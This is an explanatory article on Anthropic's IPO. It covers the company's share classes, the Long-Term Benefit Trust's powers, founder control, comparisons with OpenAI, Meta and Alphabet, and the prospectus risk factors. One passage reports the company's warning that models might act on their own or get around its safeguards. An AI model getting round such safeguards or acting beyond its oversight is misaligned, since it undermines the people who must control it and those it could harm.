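Public benefit corporation status matters most when the public purpose costs money. Directors of an ordinary company can find it very hard to refuse a takeover bid far above what the company is worth, even if they distrust the buyer. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors were in that position when Elon Musk bid for the company (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered how the sale would affect the public.

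Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, both describe:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
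| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees | Only on certain protections | None to speak of |

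Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own about an eighth of the company. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. If they did, they would own about 2.5 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the votes. The Class F share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. The trustees choose their own successors. They influence the company mainly through the directors they pick, because they don't manage it or set its strategy.

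### Who wins a disagreement

The founders win any ordinary shareholder vote on which most of them agree. Public shareholders can decide the result only if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, in which case the founders' special share follows the Class A vote.

The trust should win board votes because it picks four of the seven directors, but its hold on one of those seats is less secure. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

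Without that seat, the trust would have only three directors of its own, which is not a majority. It had no majority in late October anyway. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board seats and shows that the empty one belonged to the trust, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors.

The founders can also end the trust, but only if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could together use this power to overrule the trustees in a dispute about a model's safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

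Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the trust. They can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the voting shares, excluding the founders' special share, for a year, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). If 9 billion of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares carried votes, a 10 percent stake would cost about $108 billion at $120 a share. Someone who bought in the IPO could not qualify before November 2027.

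Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated safety officer decide whether a model's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much of the risk. In a dispute over one release, Amodei would therefore probably get his way at first. The trust could later replace directors, and the new board could replace him, but by then customers might have been using the model for months.

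### How other companies arrange control

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What they own |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders three | The trust has no financial stake; the founders own about an eighth |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | A large personal stake |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half the votes | Less than 15% |
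| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, through shares with ten votes each | A little over a tenth |

Public shareholders have little say at any of these companies, and people can't yet buy OpenAI shares on the stock market. Zuckerberg and Musk lose billions of dollars when their shares fall, so they have a strong reason to want what other shareholders want, but Anthropic's trustees lose nothing. The trustees are therefore more likely to be too cautious for investors, and the founders are more likely to be reckless.

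OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director, and that the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper, the foundation has a clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's trust does. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the ordinary release decisions.

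OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back as chief executive four days later, after employees revolted and investors objected. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode shows that directors may be unable to use a legal power when staff can threaten to leave. A dispute about a dangerous model could go differently, though, since an independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety.

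OpenAI's structure could still change before it lists. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who expected the company to ask state attorneys general for looser terms if its structure prevented an IPO at a reasonable valuation.

### Risks that most technology companies don't list

Technology companies usually warn investors about competitors, lawsuits and data breaches. Anthropic's risk factors, which run to 90 pages according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), include more unusual ones. In *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书*, 虎嗅网 (2026) counted nine risk factors about safety, six of which concerned AI itself, including its use in weapons and cyberattacks, models acting on their own, and AI improving itself.

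Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It told investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate and that people or models might get around them. It also said it might delay a release, restrict who can use a model or withhold one completely, which would reduce its sales.

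A harmful model could also leave Anthropic with bills that its insurance would not cover. The company warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*). Suppose a mistake by Larch, the invented patent translator, costs a customer $50 million, and Larch has $10 million of insurance and $20 million of other assets. The customer could recover at most $30 million, and Larch's shareholders would lose their whole investment but owe nothing more.

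The same limit protects Anthropic's shareholders. If its models caused $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders could lose the roughly $1.6 trillion that their shares were worth in early December, and victims, governments and insurers would bear the rest. Investors who care only about their own money therefore have much less reason than the public to worry about a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else.

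Anthropic is already paying legal costs. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It paid $450 million on August 19, 2026, and the next payment is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner, according to AllMind. If the IPO counts, the payment is due around December 20. The settlement equals about 4 percent of Anthropic's sales over the past year, which is affordable, but it doesn't protect the company from claims by other copyright owners.

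Anthropic's dispute with the US government could have cost it more. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case. The government had 60 days to appeal, so a higher court could still reverse the decision.

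Two months after the ruling, Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among its risks. It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company with many government customers could lose sales whenever it refuses a use that officials want.

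### Whether investors paid less because of all this

Some analysts expected a lower price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status "could cause some investors to discount the stock." The same month, PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. PitchBook did not yet know that the founders would take control and that the trust would keep its powers.

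By the time Anthropic set its share price, investors knew about the trust, the founders' votes and the warnings of catastrophe. They also knew that future models might soon reach the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because Anthropic had said so on November 2. It still sold more shares than planned, and at a higher price. Investors and analysts who explained their doubts in public mostly mentioned the valuation, competition, interest rates and the cost of compute.

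This is good evidence that control and safety did not put off enough investors to damage the share sale. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the price might otherwise have been higher. Some of Anthropic's backers had hoped for a $2 trillion valuation, but the slowdown in its sales explains the shortfall at least as well as its governance does.

The share price is also a poor guide to how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Suppose an investor values a company by dividing next year's cash by 7 percent, as in the earlier Larch example, then decides the company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that wipes out the shares. The investor should then divide by 7.1 percent, which lowers the value by only about 1.4 percent. A 1-in-100 chance would lower it by 12.5 percent, but Anthropic's shares have moved by that much within days for other reasons.

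The risk of human extinction would not lower the price a purely financial investor would pay for Anthropic, because selling its shares to buy Walmart would give no protection. The disclosure about AI-accelerated progress could even raise the price, since that progress worries safety researchers but is also central to Anthropic's business plan.

Research on founder control is mixed. Dual-class companies, which give some shares more votes than others, made up 15 of the 31 US technology IPOs in 2025. Lichtenberg, citing Ritter's figures, reported that since 1980 technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single share class have trailed by 2.4 points.

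Founder control probably did not cause most of that gap. Founders of the most sought-after companies can demand the most votes, so the dual-class group includes Google and Facebook. Investors may also have insisted on a lower price at the start, which would have raised their later returns.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that US dual-class companies had lower valuations the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of ownership. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste later found that dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar companies but lose this advantage as they age. If Anthropic follows this pattern, investors may not mind its structure now but could object more in several years, when the founders have given away most of their shares and still control the votes.

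There is much less evidence on public benefit corporations, because few have listed and all are far smaller than Anthropic. Examples include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike the structure because it gives the board more power, but Veeva's shareholders approved its conversion to a public benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it listed.

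Anthropic's mission has one cost that investors can measure. The company put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of its total, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $100 billion at the early December price. A buyer who values Anthropic on its fully diluted share count has already accounted for these shares.

### Whether public shareholders will weaken safety

Critics expect a daily share price to make it harder for AI companies to be cautious. Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic made a safety decision that hurt its profits, its share price would react and investors would press the company to change course. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the pressure would have to come through the founders' and employees' own wealth.

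NPR reported an estimate that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, or about $44 million each on average. If a delayed model made the shares fall by 5 percent, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Employees can also vote on one of the trust's directors, and many of them could find work at a competitor within weeks. But many joined because they care about safety, and people who are already rich can more easily accept losses from being cautious.

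Anthropic itself could easily afford a delay. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch. If a pause kept Anthropic's quarterly sales flat at $17 billion when they would otherwise have grown 25 percent, it would lose about $4 billion of revenue, less than 2 percent of the roughly $250 billion it had after the IPO. The cost would be higher if customers left for a competitor, but Anthropic would still be better able to wait than before it listed. Amodei made a similar argument on the first day of trading, when he promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe.

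Competition weakened Anthropic's safety commitments before public shareholders could. In February 2026, nine months before the IPO, the company dropped its promise not to train more dangerous models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except for measures such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also thought it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

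The filings offer little evidence that Anthropic softened its warnings as the IPO approached. The first version mentioned existential risks "to humanity," and a later version quoted by NPR mentioned such risks "to society," but these may be different passages. Over the same weeks, Anthropic added its much more specific warning about AI-accelerated progress. The trust also gained protection from outside investors. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, according to Fortune, but now all seven founders must agree.

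Listing has made Anthropic more open. In early October, loops complained that outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust, and three weeks later Anthropic published it with the prospectus. OpenAI has not had to publish comparable documents, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it hard to know how well OpenAI is governed.

Anthropic's statements about safety now also carry more legal risk. People who bought shares in the IPO can sue the company over an important false statement in its prospectus, even if it was an honest mistake. Delaware law lets shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors failed to balance its duties. People who own no shares can't bring that kind of case, and courts usually accept directors' decisions if they were informed, rational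 and free of conflicts of interest.

These laws punish misleading statements more reliably than dangerous products. A company that warns investors clearly and then releases a harmful model has a good defense if its shareholders sue, though perhaps not if the people it harmed do. The laws also give companies a reason to promise less. If Anthropic promised 90 days of outside testing for every new model and skipped it once, investors would have a clear claim that it had misled them, but courts usually dismiss complaints about vague promises to act responsibly.
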